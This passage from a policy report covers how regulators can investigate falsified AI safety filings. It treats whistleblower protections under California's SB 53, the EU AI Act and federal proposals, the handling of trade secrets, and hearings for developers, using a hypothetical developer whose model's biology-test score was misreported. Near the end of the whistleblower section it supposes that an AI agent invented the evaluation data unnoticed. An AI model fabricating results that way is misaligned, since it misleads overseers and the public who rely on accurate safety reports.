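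AI companies also have unusual financial power over their staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares unless the company arranges it, so the company can threaten much more than their salaries.

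The law protects workers who report fabrication better than those who report many other dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection. It covers workers who report a violation of any law, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. A Tarnfield engineer who reported that the 6% figure was invented would therefore have a stronger legal position than one who reported a danger in T4 that broke no rule.

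SB 53 has its own protections for employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, if such an employee shows that reporting a violation contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue for retaliation and recover their legal fees.

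Outside testers have much less protection. The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that it also dropped third-party evaluators at the last minute, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them going to a regulator. If an outside laboratory ran T4's biology test and got 29%, its staff might be the only people outside Tarnfield who knew the published figure was false.

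The federal proposals have a similar gap. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed whistleblower protections for AI as an amendment to the annual defence bill. These would cover employees and contractors, but not unpaid academics or other outsiders who test models. Sayidali and colleagues also want a rule like the one the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses in finance, which makes it a violation merely to impose an agreement that silences whistleblowers. Even an unenforceable agreement can frighten someone who doesn't know it can't be enforced. One company paid $18 million under the SEC's rule.

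Employees also need to believe that someone competent will read the report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier laboratories in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and the article doesn't include the number of respondents, so the result is only suggestive.

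The AI Office lets whistleblowers attach documents to their reports, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells the whistleblower what it has done about the report. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

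A whistleblower usually sees only part of what happened. The former Tarnfield employee has the log of a single run, so an investigator would still need the full list of runs. Silence from insiders also doesn't show that a filing is honest, particularly if an AI agent invented the data and no human noticed.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit who sees their evidence. Logs of T4's successful answers might help someone build a biological weapon. A copy of its weights on a government computer would give thieves another target, and a competitor could learn a lot from Tarnfield's training records.

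These are mostly arguments for controlling how an investigator works. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that auditors can't see directly, though an investigator who suspects fraud would then have to trust the system and whoever set it up.

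The European Commission must consider whether an outside expert has adequate security before appointing them to test a model, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to keep secrets. In California, officials have to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing reports to other agencies. These precautions are sensible, but an official who worries too much about leaks could keep evidence from the only agency able to act on it.

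Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what the public learns. The Office could still publish T4's corrected score, and disclose that Tarnfield had misreported it, without releasing any answers. Customers need this information to decide whether to leave, and the risk of losing them helps deter fabrication.

### A fair hearing for the developer

Tarnfield might have a good explanation for the 29% run, so it should have a chance to give one before losing its certificate. Under the EU's rules, a developer facing a possible fine receives the documents cited in the Commission's preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to answer those findings. Its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the evidence under confidentiality rules, with some exceptions. The developer can also object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified.

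A full hearing before any action could take too long if T4 was dangerous. American law sometimes allows officials to act first. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that it had to give him a prompt one afterwards. ARI proposes a similar approach for AI, in which an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

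The evidence required could therefore increase with the consequences for the developer. The Office might need no suspicion to ask for T4's logs, credible evidence that the results are false to suspend its certificate for a few days, and proof at a hearing to revoke it. ARI would also protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. Without that protection, an honest company that found a bug in its scoring script might not report it.

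The American Constitution generally allows the same people to investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board could investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence, unless there was a specific reason to think it was biased. A legislature could therefore let the Office certify T4, investigate it and revoke the certificate. Tarnfield would have more reason to trust the outcome if the officials who decided on revocation had not led the investigation.
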